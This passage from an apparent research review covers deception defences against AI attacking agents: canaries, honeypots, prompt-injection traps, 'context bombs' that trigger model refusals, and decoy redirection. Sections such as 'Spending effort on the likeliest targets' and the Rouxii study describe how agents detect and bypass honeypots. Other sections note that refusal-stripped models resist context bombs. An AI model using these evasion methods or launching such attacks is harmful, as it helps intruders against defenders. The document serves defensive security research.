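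The greater difficulty is deciding whom to slow down. LaBrea could treat every connection as hostile because it answered only for unused addresses. An AI provider has to pick out abusers from paying customers on the same service. Abusers are rare, so the provider faces the same base-rate problem as intrusion detection. Suppose a provider with a million accounts has 1,000 abusive ones, and its detector flags 90% of abusers and 1% of everyone else. If it slowed down every flagged account, it would slow down 900 abusers and 9,990 innocent customers.

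A person asking an occasional question might barely notice an extra 10 seconds, but a customer whose software makes 200 requests a day, one after another, would lose 33 minutes. If that software has a timeout shorter than the delay, it would stop working, and automatic retries would add to the provider's load. The customer would also struggle to find the cause, since a deliberate delay looks much like a busy server.

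Spamd's default settings, described in its OpenBSD manual, suggest one way to limit this harm. A provider could delay new accounts only briefly, as spamd does with unknown senders, and reserve longer delays for accounts with stronger evidence against them. This might not drive away many abusers, though, because a competitor who wants one particular model's answers has a reason to wait, while spammers could easily move on to another mail server. Longer delays would be more useful if staff reviewed the account in the meantime and could block an abuser before they finished collecting answers, or restore a customer's normal speed.

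## Whether AI attackers take the bait

Decoys confused and frustrated the people in the Tularosa study. An attacking AI agent can read every file it finds and follow several leads at once. Decoys that fool people may therefore fail against agents, or fool them for different reasons.

The two largest tests of ordinary decoys against AI come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Horizon3.ai sells a security product called NodeZero, and Tracebit sells canaries. Tracebit describes attacking agents as an existential threat to a company like itself, so it had good reason to run the test but also reason to hope for a particular result.

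### What models mark on a questionnaire

Researchers at Horizon3.ai gave 21 language models from ten providers *Honeyquest*, a questionnaire in which 47 people had marked what they would attack in pieces of a web application (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026, *Hacking the Hackers*). Each model saw the same 174 pieces, which contained harmless lines, real weaknesses and traps. The models gave 10,962 answers in total, which works out at three per model for each piece.

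The models fell for traps about twice as often as people did:

| Material | Models that took the bait | People who took the bait |
|---|---|---|
| File listings | 82% | 42% |
| Web server settings (.htaccess files) | 87% | 54% |
| Replies from a web server | 84% | 36% |
| Requests to a web server | 70% | 30% |
| All | 78.5% | 37% |

Obvious bait worked especially well. The models took planted credentials and keys 83% to 100% of the time, so a file called "passwords.txt" makes a good trap for a model, even though an experienced person might suspect it.

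The models also identified real weaknesses 77.6% of the time, compared with 44% for people. The models therefore marked traps and real weaknesses at almost the same rate. Part of the gap between models and people may come from the models' readiness to mark anything that looks exploitable. Marking an extra item on a questionnaire has no downside, unlike an extra attack on a real network, which takes time and may set off an alarm.

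Decoys also failed to distract the models from real weaknesses. Deception had reduced people's chance of finding a real weakness by about 22%. For the models, the reduction was 9.9%, which was not statistically significant. A model can mark both the trap and the real weakness, so Prinos and colleagues advise defenders to use decoys for detection and to assume that the real target is still under attack.

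Their most surprising result was that models usually attacked traps they had noticed. When a model mentioned a trap in its written reasoning, it attacked anyway 73.4% of the time and avoided the trap only 20% of the time. Models that recognised more traps were no better at avoiding them (rank correlation 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Claude Opus 4.8 recognised traps in 98% of its reasoning and fell for 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick recognised traps in only 10% of its reasoning and fell for 68%.

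The published examples suggest some caution about the 73.4%. In one, Kimi K2.5 correctly flagged two lines as canaries, then attacked a different trap that it had missed on another line. If the figure includes many such ordinary mistakes, it overstates how often models knowingly attacked a trap. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 considered whether a very old version number might belong to a honeypot and decided that it was worth probing anyway. That was a reasonable gamble, since being wrong on a questionnaire had no consequences.

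hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, notes that each model answered in a single turn, without tools or memory. The questionnaire also covers only the first look at a target and none of what follows a break-in. It can therefore show what attracts a model, but not how far an agent gets before it touches a decoy.

### What agents do in a live cloud account

In *AI Agents vs. Canaries*, Tracebit had ten models attack a real AWS account that it had built for the test. The agents made 951 attacks, and those that gained administrator control took 14 minutes on average. A canary raised an alarm a median of eight minutes before an agent's first critical action.

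Brucato (2026) reports in *Webinar* that canaries gave a warning in time in 95.9% of the runs in which the agent compromised the account. In about one successful attack in 25, therefore, they gave no warning before the damage began. The 95.9% figure is the most quoted result, and Tracebit sometimes words it as if it covered all 951 runs. Tracebit also reports that the median time to the first touch of a canary was under two minutes.

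The agents' instructions probably made them more likely to trigger the canaries. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026), which reports a follow-up in July, describes an account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths. The agents received a key with few permissions. They were told to act as red-teamers, explore the whole environment, be stealthy where possible and achieve as much as they could without destroying anything. If the June agents had similar orders, they had good reason to open whatever they found.

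An agent with a narrower goal would be harder to catch. If an account stores 21 secrets and one is a decoy, an agent that reads all 21 is certain to raise an alarm, but an agent that reads three at random has only a 14% chance (3/21) of doing so.

Tracebit has since tested the attack framework ARTEX. *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that all 59 runs touched a canary, most within five minutes. This is useful evidence because criminals already use ARTEX, although Tracebit again chose the environment.

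Even a reliable alarm leaves little time. In *Context bombs*, Cox (2026) considers eight minutes a real advantage but worryingly brief for a defender to spot, understand and stop an intrusion. If Tracebit counted those minutes from when the agent touched the bait, rather than from when the alert arrived, a logging delay like the one that affects Thinkst's free AWS keys could use up all eight.

Standard canaries also don't block an agent, so an agent that trips one can still reach its objective if nobody responds. In a later experiment on traps meant to stop or mislead agents, Tracebit first ran seven models in an account with only standard canaries. The agents reached at least one of their objectives in 70 of 71 runs, according to *Making attacking agents pay* (2026).

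### Decoys beside a real leak

An agent may have no reason to touch a decoy if it finds a real way in first. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a small web service that gave invented records only to callers with a valid key. A debugging page leaked that key. Elsewhere on the service, Ghifiardi placed decoys, including an old, unused internal interface and a backup file with a canary key. In one version, the interface returned endless pages of false leads.

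The attacker in his first study was a model with 9.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. In both versions with decoys, it read the real key from the debugging page and exported the records in six requests, without touching a decoy. In the version without decoys, it also found the key but kept trying the wrong address until it ran out of time.

There was only one session for each version, so this doesn't show that decoys help attackers. The two sessions with decoys also used the same random seed and the same number of tokens, and the agent never reached the part where the versions differed, so these sessions amount to little more than one observation. They do show that an agent can bypass every decoy.

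For the second study, Ghifiardi changed the debugging page itself. He compared three arrangements, using an even smaller model with 4 billion parameters and 20 sessions for each:

| What the debugging page returned | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the agent was cut off |
|---|---|---|
| The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Nothing (hardening) | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
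| A canary key (hardening and deception) | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

When an agent used the canary key, the service refused all its requests for the next 15 minutes. In the one session where this didn't happen, the model read the page but submitted a key the service didn't recognise.

Ghifiardi ran the sessions in matched sets with the same task and random seed, which allows an exact test of whether the defence mattered. In all 20 pairs, the agent succeeded against the leaky version and failed against the version with the canary. If the defence had made no difference, each of these pairs would have been equally likely to come out the other way round. The chance of all 20 pointing in the same direction would then be:

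2 × (1/2)²⁰ ≈ 0.0000019

The comparison between hardening alone and hardening with a canary is less informative, because hardening alone had already reduced exports to zero and the canary could not improve on that. Ghifiardi concludes that hardening prevented the exports, and in this experiment it clearly did. But where the defender has overlooked a second leak, a canary might prevent some thefts by cutting the agent off before it reaches that leak. Testing this would require a service that still had a real weakness elsewhere.

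The study also gave the agent the addresses to visit, so it measured what the agent did with the bait, not whether the agent would have found it. Twenty failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 16%. The study tested only two small models attacking one invented service, so it can't show how a leading commercial model would behave in a company's network.

Ghifiardi's third study dealt with the shortage of time. On Google's cloud service, he connected a honeypot's alarm to the software that controlled access to the records. He deliberately gave the attacking client a valid key, so only the alarm could stop it. The service refused the client's request for the records within 303 milliseconds of the start of a login to the honeypot. Another client completed all 100 of its legitimate requests. A script ran the checks in a fixed order and no language model took part, so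 the study shows how fast a response can be once something has touched the honeypot.

An automatic response is risky if legitimate agents also touch decoys, as one did in a later test by Ghifiardi. He therefore recommends responses that a defender can easily reverse, such as the 15-minute block.

Differences in setup may explain why Ghifiardi's first study seems to conflict with Tracebit's, in which nearly every successful agent hit a canary. Ghifiardi's agent had one goal and a short path to it, while Tracebit, in its follow-up, told agents to explore everything in an account with hundreds of resources. This suggests that defenders should put decoys where an attacker has to look.

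### What happens when the attacker expects decoys

Tracebit's June test also included agents warned that they might face deception. Tracebit reports that, across 599 scored runs, the rate of full compromise fell from 20% to 3% with this warning. In the July follow-up, full compromise meant gaining administrator control and planting a lasting way back in. Datadog Security Labs' *Autonomous offensive security agents, impactful application flaws, and fwd:cloudsec videos* points out that the warned models still tripped canaries.

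This resembles the Tularosa study, where the people who faced decoys and also received a warning made the least progress. But defenders can't easily use the result because, as Cox observes, they don't write the attacker's instructions. They could try to put a warning where the agent will read it. In its October experiment, Tracebit planted a fake security report that described real targets as canaries, and some agents avoided those targets.

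hrbrmstr sees a conflict between Tracebit's result and the questionnaire, where awareness of traps apparently gave no protection to the defender or the model. The two tests measured different things, though. The questionnaire asked the models to mark suspected traps as well as targets, so all of them had in effect been warned, and there was no unwarned group for comparison. Tracebit measured how much damage an agent did. An agent can read a decoy, raise an alarm and still be too cautious to finish the attack.

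In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro and colleagues gave some agents much more specific help than a vague warning to be suspicious. They ran three open models of 27 to 32 billion parameters against 11 arrangements of services, and repeated the whole set 12 times. One group of agents received the raw results of each probe. The other also received known signs of honeypots in those results and a rule for interpreting them.

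The extra help raised correct identification from 19% to 97% of honeypots:

| Decoy service | Identified without help | Identified with help |
|---|---|---|
| Cowrie, remote login | 98 of 144 (68%) | 141 of 144 (98%) |
| Conpot, Modbus industrial control | 0 of 216 (0%) | 194 of 216 (90%) |
| Conpot, S7 industrial control | 4 of 216 (2%) | 215 of 216 (over 99%) |
| Conpot, web page | 82 of 216 (38%) | 215 of 216 (over 99%) |
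| GasPot, fuel gauge | 5 of 216 (2%) | 214 of 216 (99%) |

The unaided agents received nearly the same evidence but rarely interpreted it as deception, especially on industrial devices. When they did, their reasoning was often sensible. One noticed that a login service accepted several nonsensical usernames, and another noticed that a device gave the same reply to every question.

The 97% is close to a best case for the attacker. Cordeiro and colleagues used well-known free honeypots and supplied the clues that expose them. A decoy that a company has customised might show none of those clues. The test included a real login service but no real industrial devices, so the false-alarm rate of 0.7% applies only to remote logins. An agent that labelled every industrial device a honeypot would have scored perfectly on that part of the test.

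Two existing attack frameworks without this help did no better than the unaided agents. PentestGPT identified 11% of the honeypots, and HackingBuddy, which attacks only login services, identified 16%. In 511 of its 1,008 encounters with honeypots, PentestGPT got stuck before reaching a verdict, and in another 115 it invented findings about services it had never contacted. Cordeiro and colleagues count the stalls as a success for the decoys, but the study had no real industrial devices for comparison, so the stalls may partly reflect PentestGPT's difficulty with unfamiliar protocols.

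Preparing an agent can therefore help either the attacker or the defender. Telling an agent only that traps exist made it less effective in Tracebit's test, while telling it how to recognise particular traps made them much less likely to fool it. Attackers can read the same honeypot research as defenders, so it would be unwise to assume that they will keep sending unprepared agents.

### Spending effort on the likeliest targets

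A reasonable guess about which machines are decoys is enough for an attacker to decide which one to attack first. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that uses such guesses to divide a limited budget for running its language model.

Before connecting, the agent probes each machine with unusual messages and compares the replies with those of known honeypots and real servers, much as Vetterl and Clayton did. This gives the machine a score b from 0 (probably a decoy) to 1 (probably real). The agent discards machines with a score below 0.5 and ranks the rest by:

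Value of a target = b × V − (1 − b) × P

V is the severity of the machine's known weakness on a scale from 0 to 1. P is a penalty for wasting effort on a honeypot, which the researchers set at 0.438 on the basis of earlier runs. Suppose machine A has a score of 0.9 and a weakness of severity 0.7, while machine B has a score of 0.55 and a weakness of severity 1:

A: 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.438 ≈ 0.59

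B: 0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 0.438 ≈ 0.35

The agent attacks A first, although B has the more serious weakness. It also subtracts a penalty for the effort it has already spent on a machine. The penalty rises when the agent is using up its budget too quickly, which discourages it from continuing to attack a target that keeps resisting. The agent may therefore give up much sooner on a tempting decoy that would have occupied an ordinary agent for hours.

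After breaking in, the agent checks the machine again. It runs a few harmless commands to see whether the machine behaves like a real operating system, then tries to send data to a computer the attacker controls. If the machine fails either test, the agent leaves.

Xie and colleagues found that this policy let agents spend their budget effectively on a pool of 12 vulnerable machines and 8 honeypots. Their setup almost guaranteed that the second check would tell the two apart, because they configured the real machines to allow outgoing connections and the honeypots to block them. If a company also blocked outgoing connections from its real servers, this check would be useless, and the company would be safer for other reasons too.

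If intruders can easily check whether a key is fake, this may also distort what defenders learn from their alarms. Gans (2026) analyses the problem mathematically in *Calibrated Bait*. In a simplified version of his argument, an intruder gains 1 from using a genuine key and loses 1 from using a fake one, so using an unchecked key is worthwhile as long as no more than half the keys are fake. A defender who wants to catch intruders would therefore like to make half the keys fake.

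But the intruder also has the most to gain from checking when half the keys are fake. Using an unchecked key then carries an expected loss of 0.5, so a test that reveals the fakes without raising an alarm is worthwhile if it takes up to 0.5 in effort, measured on the same scale. If the test takes 0.2, the defender has to reduce the share of fakes to 20% before checking stops being worthwhile. If an AI agent brings the effort down to 0.05, the share has to fall to 5%.

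In each case, the intruder keeps using keys without checking them and genuine keys remain as exposed as before, but alarms become rarer. A security team could mistake this for a fall in attacks, and Gans warns that alerts can be an unreliable measure of exposure. His result depends on how many decoys the defender already has and the cost of rearranging them, so defenders should watch for this effect but not assume it always occurs.

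Agents may already have made some checks for bait very easy. Tracebit says AI can quickly search large amounts of data for canaries that don't match their surroundings, such as a secret nobody has opened for six months. A human intruder could do the same but might not bother.

### Do stronger models resist better?

Prinos and colleagues argue that more capable models are no better at resisting bait. Every model they tested took it more often than the human average, and the lowest rate was 61%. But their figures for successive versions of the same models give a more mixed picture:

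| Earlier version | Later versions |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6: 92% | Claude Opus 4.7: 77%; Claude Opus 4.8: 73% |
| GPT-5.4: 82% | GPT-5.5: 72% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking: 61% | Kimi K2.5: 92% |

The Claude Opus and GPT models improved, while Kimi became much worse. Two small models trained for security work, Foundation-Sec and WhiteRabbitNeo, fell for 63% and 72% of traps, about the same as the best commercial models or less. Capability alone doesn't determine the result. Training and a model's willingness to mark a doubtful line probably matter too.

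Live tests offer some evidence that stronger models are harder to fool. Tracebit says it has found this, and expects its published research to end up in future models' training data. When it combined nine traps designed to mislead or delay agents, four models reached no objective in 40 runs, but OpenAI's Astra reached at least one objective in 8 of 10 runs. Astra's skill at attacking may explain its success as much as any resistance to deception does.

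The small model that ignored every decoy in Ghifiardi's first study may never have noticed them, so its result isn't evidence of resistance. A stronger model might explore more and so be more likely to touch a decoy, but it might also be better at recognising decoys, and nobody has yet separated these effects.

The tests leave out some of the most capable models. Tracebit wrote in July that it could not test Claude Fable because of the model's safeguards. Ordinary criminals would run into the same safeguards. Tracebit also had not compared open models whose safeguards someone has removed, which may be the more worrying gap.

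### Looking for AI agents among real attackers

AI agents have attacked real systems in several recorded cases, which makes the laboratory results more relevant. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Agents carried out 80% to 90% of the work. Gans mentions a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for AI models, that began with an automated test of AI agents. Investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

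Neither case shows how often agents attack or how they respond to decoys outside a laboratory. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say that almost nothing is known about how agents typically behave, and recommend that people who already run honeypots start recording agent activity.

The researchers Reworr and Volkov began using honeypots to look for AI agents in late 2024. They modified the honeypot Cowrie and made their servers easy to find through search engines that hackers use. The honeypot's replies contained prompt injections, which are instructions that a language model might follow but an ordinary script would ignore. A visitor that followed them and answered faster than a person could type was probably an AI agent.

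This method can miss agents that ignore the planted instructions. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) note that developers increasingly train models to resist prompt injection. Such a honeypot is therefore likely to undercount attacking agents, and its count could fall even while their number rises.

Their own system instead makes the agent supply revealing information to get something it wants, and also tries to identify which model is attacking. For example, a fake deployment service might require a written explanation of a change before it hands over credentials. The wording and details of the agent's explanation give clues to the model behind it. The service may also request the model's name as part of the connection procedure.

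Pasquini and colleagues rate each such requirement by how differently two attackers respond to it. They use the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities of each answer. Suppose a form asks for a reason, and one model writes "maintenance" 80% of the time and "security" 20% of the time, while another does the reverse:

Distance = ½ × (|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6

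A distance of 0 means that the two models always answer alike, and a distance of 1 means that their answers never overlap. A useful trap relies on a request for which the distance is close to 1.

The system can also identify the *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Some harnesses hide passwords from the model by replacing them with a mask. If an agent later tries to log in with the masked version, the attempt reveals that its harness masks passwords. The system can also hold a request open to measure how long the harness waits before timing out.

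In tests with 15 models, the system named the right one 90% to 92% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. In a separate test with four harnesses, it was right in 92% of runs. The researchers then told six models to give a false name. This made the names unreliable, but the agents' writing still helped to identify them.

These results apply to a fixed list of candidates, and an attacker could use a model that isn't on it. In the one real campaign that Pasquini and colleagues cite, the security firm Palo Alto Networks identified DeepSeek and a harness called Hermes Agent only because the attacker had accidentally exposed the logs. If the method works as well outside the laboratory, defenders could test their decoys against the models attacking them. That would be valuable because the rate at which models on the questionnaire took the bait varied from 61% to 92%.

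## Traps that stop, slow or redirect an attacking agent

Ordinary canaries alert defenders to an attacking AI agent but don't stop it, so researchers have built decoys whose contents and replies influence what the agent does next.

### The first traps for language models

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents Mantis, a free program that uses prompt injection against attackers. Mantis runs decoy services with obvious weaknesses beside the real ones. When a visitor exploits one of these weaknesses, the decoy's reply contains planted instructions that a person wouldn't see. Innocent visitors rarely receive them because they are unlikely to break into the decoy. The researchers also found that agents were easier to steer once an attack seemed to be working.

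The instructions can lead the agent into a tarpit, here a fake file system that creates new folders as fast as the agent opens them. They can also make the agent compromise its own operator's machine. The researchers tested both on three attack programs, mostly running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mantis achieved its aim in about 95% of runs, and attackers reached the real target in under 3%. Without Mantis, attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time for most combinations of program, model and target. The researchers chose easy targets because they couldn't have credited Mantis with stopping an agent that would have failed anyway.

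*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) extended the idea to 15 techniques, most of which need no prompt injection. It reports a 100% success rate in protecting 11 practice machines. In one experiment, an agent consistently followed a chain of 250 nested folders with enticing names to the end. In another, a list of more than 2,000 files stayed in the agent's history and made every later step 60 times slower. But the researchers counted a planted falsehood as successful once it entered the agent's notes, whether or not the attack then failed. They also assumed that no human would help an agent that got stuck.

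Newer agents cope much better with such traps. For *AgentSnare*, researchers protected 15 web applications with 13 traps based on these two projects, then attacked each application with four models from 2026. The attacks succeeded in 29 of the 60 combinations of model and application, the same number as without the traps. The agents ignored six traps unrelated to the attack they were trying, and dropped five more after one or two checks. The last two traps disguised information, but the agents saw through the disguise and continued with an attack that was already working.

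A trap prepared in advance therefore has to match what the agent is looking for, or exploit something other than its curiosity.

### Stopping an agent with its own refusals

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some providers also cut off conversations about forbidden subjects. A *context bomb* is a short text planted to set off these safeguards in an attacking model. The defender puts it in a canary, such as a decoy entry in a password store. An agent that searches the store reads the text along with the real passwords. The model or its provider then refuses to continue, which stops the attack. Reading the canary also raises the usual alarm.

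Ayzenshteyn and colleagues had already listed this technique, and Tracebit tested it on a larger scale in July 2026. The main difficulty was that an agent has usually read tens of thousands of tokens before it finds the decoy, and a text that stops a model in a fresh conversation mostly fails in such a long one. Tracebit tried many texts on agents doing routine work in a small simulated account and kept the few that still worked. Texts about dangerous biology stopped the leading Western models, and texts in Chinese about politically sensitive subjects often stopped Chinese models run by Chinese providers.

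The main test consisted of 152 attacks by five models on Tracebit's AWS account. Some attacks took place in a clean account, and the others in an account with one added decoy that contained a context bomb:

| Attacking model | Result | Clean account | With a context bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Gained administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| All five | Gained administrator access and planted a way back in | 36% | 1% |
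| All five | Completed at least one attack path | 91% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gained administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Gained administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Completed at least one attack path | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Completed at least one attack path | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Completed at least one attack path | 80% | 22% |

The differences are too large to be chance, but a model that never succeeded may still have a true success rate well above zero. If Tracebit divided the runs evenly, each model made about 15 attacks in each kind of account, and 15 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 22%.

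The clean account also had no canaries, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the decoy and its text. The text probably accounts for nearly all of it, since agents that faced only ordinary canaries in Tracebit's October test almost always reached an objective.

A context bomb can't protect anything the agent attacks before reading the bomb. Some agents completed minor attacks first, but serious attacks nearly always involved enough exploring to find the decoy. As with ordinary canaries, an agent sent to steal one particular file might never touch the decoy.

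Attackers can also adapt. If an agent keeps stopping, its operator can find the responsible text in the log and filter it out. In *Prompt Injections for Defense*, Schneier (2026) notes that the technique works only on models with safeguards, and expects more attackers to run models without them.

In September, Tracebit tested "abliterated" models, which have had their refusals removed. *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* describes a new text that doesn't depend on a refusal and stopped both Qwen3.8-27B and an abliterated version of it. Across 82 attacks, the abliterated versions gained administrator access 2.3% of the time, compared with 20.5% for the original, which is consistent with 1 success in 43 attacks and 8 in 39. Removing the refusals may therefore have made the model a worse attacker. But Qwen3.8-27B is fairly small, and the result may not apply to a leading model without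 refusals.

The original technique depends on models reacting too strongly. A model that could distinguish between finding a forbidden subject in a file and being asked to help with it would have no reason to stop. Developers have good reason to fix this, because anyone can use similar text to halt a legitimate agent. Malware authors had already planted such text to stop AI tools from analysing their programs. But a complete fix for planted text in general may be impossible. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* cites a warning from the NCSC that language models do not inherently separate data from instructions.

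A company's own agents can also read the decoy. An ordinary canary would then only raise a false alarm, but a context bomb could interrupt the agent's work. Tracebit suggests using texts that affect only models the company doesn't run. However, a company that runs Claude would then have no context bomb against attackers who use Claude, and Anthropic has reported such attackers. Tracebit also argues that an agent fixing a specific problem reads fewer secrets than an intruder. This is reasonable, but it doesn't help with an agent whose job is to check every secret in the account.

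### Making an attack slower and more expensive

In October 2026, Tracebit published a test of nine other traps, used separately and together. Seven models made 773 attacks, about ten for each model and arrangement, with a two-hour limit. Ordinary canaries were present throughout, so this test shows the effect of the added traps more clearly than the July test does. Tracebit calls all nine context bombs, although they mostly work by misleading the agent or wasting its time.

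One trap gives the agent encrypted material that takes work to crack. It increased GLM 5.3's average time to its first objective from 4 minutes to 31, but the model still reached an objective in all ten runs. The trap therefore helps only if the defender uses the extra 27 minutes.

By contrast, the fake security report that labelled real targets as canaries reduced the number of runs in which four of the models reached an objective from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. This resembles deterrence, since the agents gave up on targets they could have exploited. Using such a report is also risky, because an attacker who realises it is fake has a list of real targets.

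With all nine traps in place, results fell sharply:

| Measure | Ordinary canaries | Canaries and nine traps |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached an objective | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Average objectives per run | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| Model cost per objective (six models) | $1.33 | $31.10 |

The last row is a 23-fold increase, but the attackers' bills did not rise 23-fold. The calculation is:

Cost per objective = average cost per run / average objectives per run

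For Astra, the average cost per run rose from $5.55 to $21.77, while the average number of objectives achieved fell from 2.4 to 1.1. The cost per objective went from $2.31 to $19.79, almost nine times as much. Across the models, the cost per objective rose 23-fold, mostly because of attacks that achieved nothing. Objectives became about 11 times rarer, which implies that the cost per run only roughly doubled, and $31 is still very little to pay for a company's data.

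The reduction in successful attacks also depends on what one counts. Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports a cut of up to 91% in the number of objectives reached. The share of runs that reached any objective fell by 81%. The smaller figure is more relevant to a defender for whom a single theft would be a disaster.

The average also hides large differences between models. Of the 13 successful runs, 8 were Astra's, 3 were Opus's and 2 were GLM's, out of ten runs each. An attacker can also run several agents at once. If each had a 30% chance of success, as Opus did, and the runs were independent, the chance that at least one of five would succeed is:

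1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

Five agents would also probably set off more alarms. Tracebit accepts that some attackers have plenty of time and money, and considers keeping an agent from its objective more valuable than wasting its resources.

Even so, the traps gave defenders time against every model. Within five minutes, agents reached an objective in 41 of 71 runs with ordinary canaries and in none of the 70 runs with the traps. Astra's runs became nine times longer, averaging 81 minutes, though this includes work it did after reaching an objective.

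Tracebit excluded runs in which the model refused, the provider blocked it or something broke, so refusals didn't count as successes for the traps. But if the traps made refusals more common, the remaining runs with and without traps may not be fully comparable. Tracebit also designed the traps, the account and the scoring, and is adding the techniques to its product. It admits to being "naturally biased", so a replication by a team with no commercial interest in the results would be stronger evidence than another test by Tracebit.

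### Decoys that adapt to the attacker

AgentSnare builds a decoy machine while the agent explores it. A program in front of the web application advertises a maintenance login in places where attackers usually look. If the agent logs in and asks for a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model invents one that fits the agent's earlier discoveries and suggests somewhere to look next. Another program records every invented detail and answers repeated requests from that record, so the details don't change between commands.

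The researchers trained the small model by simulating attacks. At each step they generated several possible decoys, tested how a simulated attacker would react and kept the one that held its attention best. They then compared the finished system with other defences, giving each attacker three attempts at each application:

| Defence | Combinations of model and application exploited |
|---|---|
| None | 29 of 60 |
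| 13 fixed traps | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd, a honeypot run by a language model | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 0 of 60 |

The three decoy machines had the same entrance, so the differences between them come mainly from what the agents found inside. A smaller test suggests that consistency matters a lot. In that test, an attacker exploited 6 of 15 applications when they had no defence, and 4 when a larger general-purpose model invented the decoys without keeping a record. Adding the record reduced this to 1, and the complete system reduced it to 0. AgentSnare also answered commands in about 0.16 seconds, which avoids the long pauses that gave away decoys in *Honeyval*.

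AgentSnare leaves the real application open to attack, yet none of the agents succeeded. They spent only about half of their actions on the decoy, so lost time may not fully explain their failure. They also mistook fake evidence for real evidence, and 648 of their 724 claims to have completed the task relied on something from the decoy. But each run ended after 200 actions at most, and a more persistent attacker might return to the real application.

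To test whether expecting decoys helps an agent, the researchers tried Rouxii, the agent that Cordeiro and colleagues gave known signs of honeypots. It exploited 3 of 15 applications when they had no defence and none when AgentSnare protected them. Fake evidence was the basis for 78% of its claims, compared with 97% for an ordinary agent using the same model.

AgentTrap, a similar system, had much weaker results. It places a decoy address beside the real one in a web application and adapts its replies to the attacker's behaviour. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) tested it with eight attack programs, each making three attempts with each of two models. The attackers exploited the real weakness in 46 of 48 runs without a defence (95.8%), 44 with a decoy that gave fixed replies, and 38 with AgentTrap (79.2%).

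AgentTrap reduced the number of successful attacks by eight, and six of those eight were by two programs, CAI and PentestAgent. Claude Code exploited the real weakness every time. Nearly every attack on AgentTrap's target succeeded when it was undefended, and a decoy has little time to distract an agent that can quickly find a real way in. This may partly explain why the results differ from AgentSnare's.

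### Moving the attacker to a copy

Roh and colleagues dealt with this problem by changing where an attacker's requests go. Their defence, the Gingerbread House, works in three steps.

Before any attack, an AI agent reads the application's code and lists up to ten places where an attack seems likely. A second agent uses the list to plan lures, such as honeytokens, fake pages and hints that lead to those pages. Automatic checks then confirm, among other things, that no decoy page has the same address as a real one. Planning typically cost $2.00 to $2.40 per application and took 7 to 16 minutes.

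During an attack, a program called a router monitors each client. It puts a client on a watch list for suspicious behaviour, such as a burst of requests for pages that don't exist. It marks the client as hostile if the client interacts with a lure, uses a honeytoken or sends a recognisable attack to one of the predicted places. The router follows fixed rules, so the basic version needs no language model at this stage.

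The router sends the request that exposed the client, and every later request from that client, to the *shadow*. This is an isolated copy of the application with its own fake secret.

Roh and colleagues tested the defence against Claude Opus 4.8 and against ARTEX:

| Attacker and applications | Original compromised, no defence | Original compromised, with defence | Only the shadow compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
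| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 applications | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, same 40 applications | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new applications | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The second row should be read with caution, because only 31 of ARTEX's 40 defended runs were valid. ARTEX used a forbidden web tool in seven of the invalid runs, and the application failed to start properly in the other two. None of those seven runs compromised the original, so excluding them doesn't hide a failure of the defence. ARTEX had compromised 30 applications without the defence that also had a valid run with it. It compromised none of the 30 in the defended runs, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11.6%.

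The last column shows why the defence redirected working attacks instead of preventing them. The shadow is a clone with the same vulnerability as the original. ARTEX found the vulnerability, wrote a working attack and used it on the clone. Nobody had repaired the original, so it remained open to any client the router hadn't marked.

The defence therefore depends on recognising an attacker early. The router typically needed five or six requests to identify ARTEX, which took less than half a minute. In two of the 31 valid runs on the first set of applications, recognisable attacks reached the original application before the router identified ARTEX, but they failed. In another run, ARTEX sent 31,409 requests for a page that didn't exist before it opened a lure. The planning agent had listed the vulnerable place for only 22 of 39 applications. For the other 17, safety depended on ARTEX touching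 a lure or attacking another listed place first.

An attacker who changes identity could exploit this. In the experiment, all of the attacker's requests arrived through one channel, so the router could always identify their sender. On the internet, the router would have to rely on something like a network address or a login session, and an attacker with a new one would start again as an unknown client. By then, the attacker might have perfected an attack on the shadow and need only one request to repeat it on the original.

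If that request went to a predicted place and looked like an attack, the router would still send it to the shadow. If the planning agent had not predicted the place, the request would probably get through, and practising in the shadow could have helped the attacker. Roh and colleagues did not test this, and they acknowledge that identifying clients is the most vulnerable assumption in their design.

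They also did not compare the shadow with blocking a client once the router has recognised it, which might have protected the originals just as well. A shadow's advantage is that the attacker may not realise anything has happened and may leave with false information. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs with the basic or an extended version of the defence. In five of those runs, its report also identified something else as a decoy.

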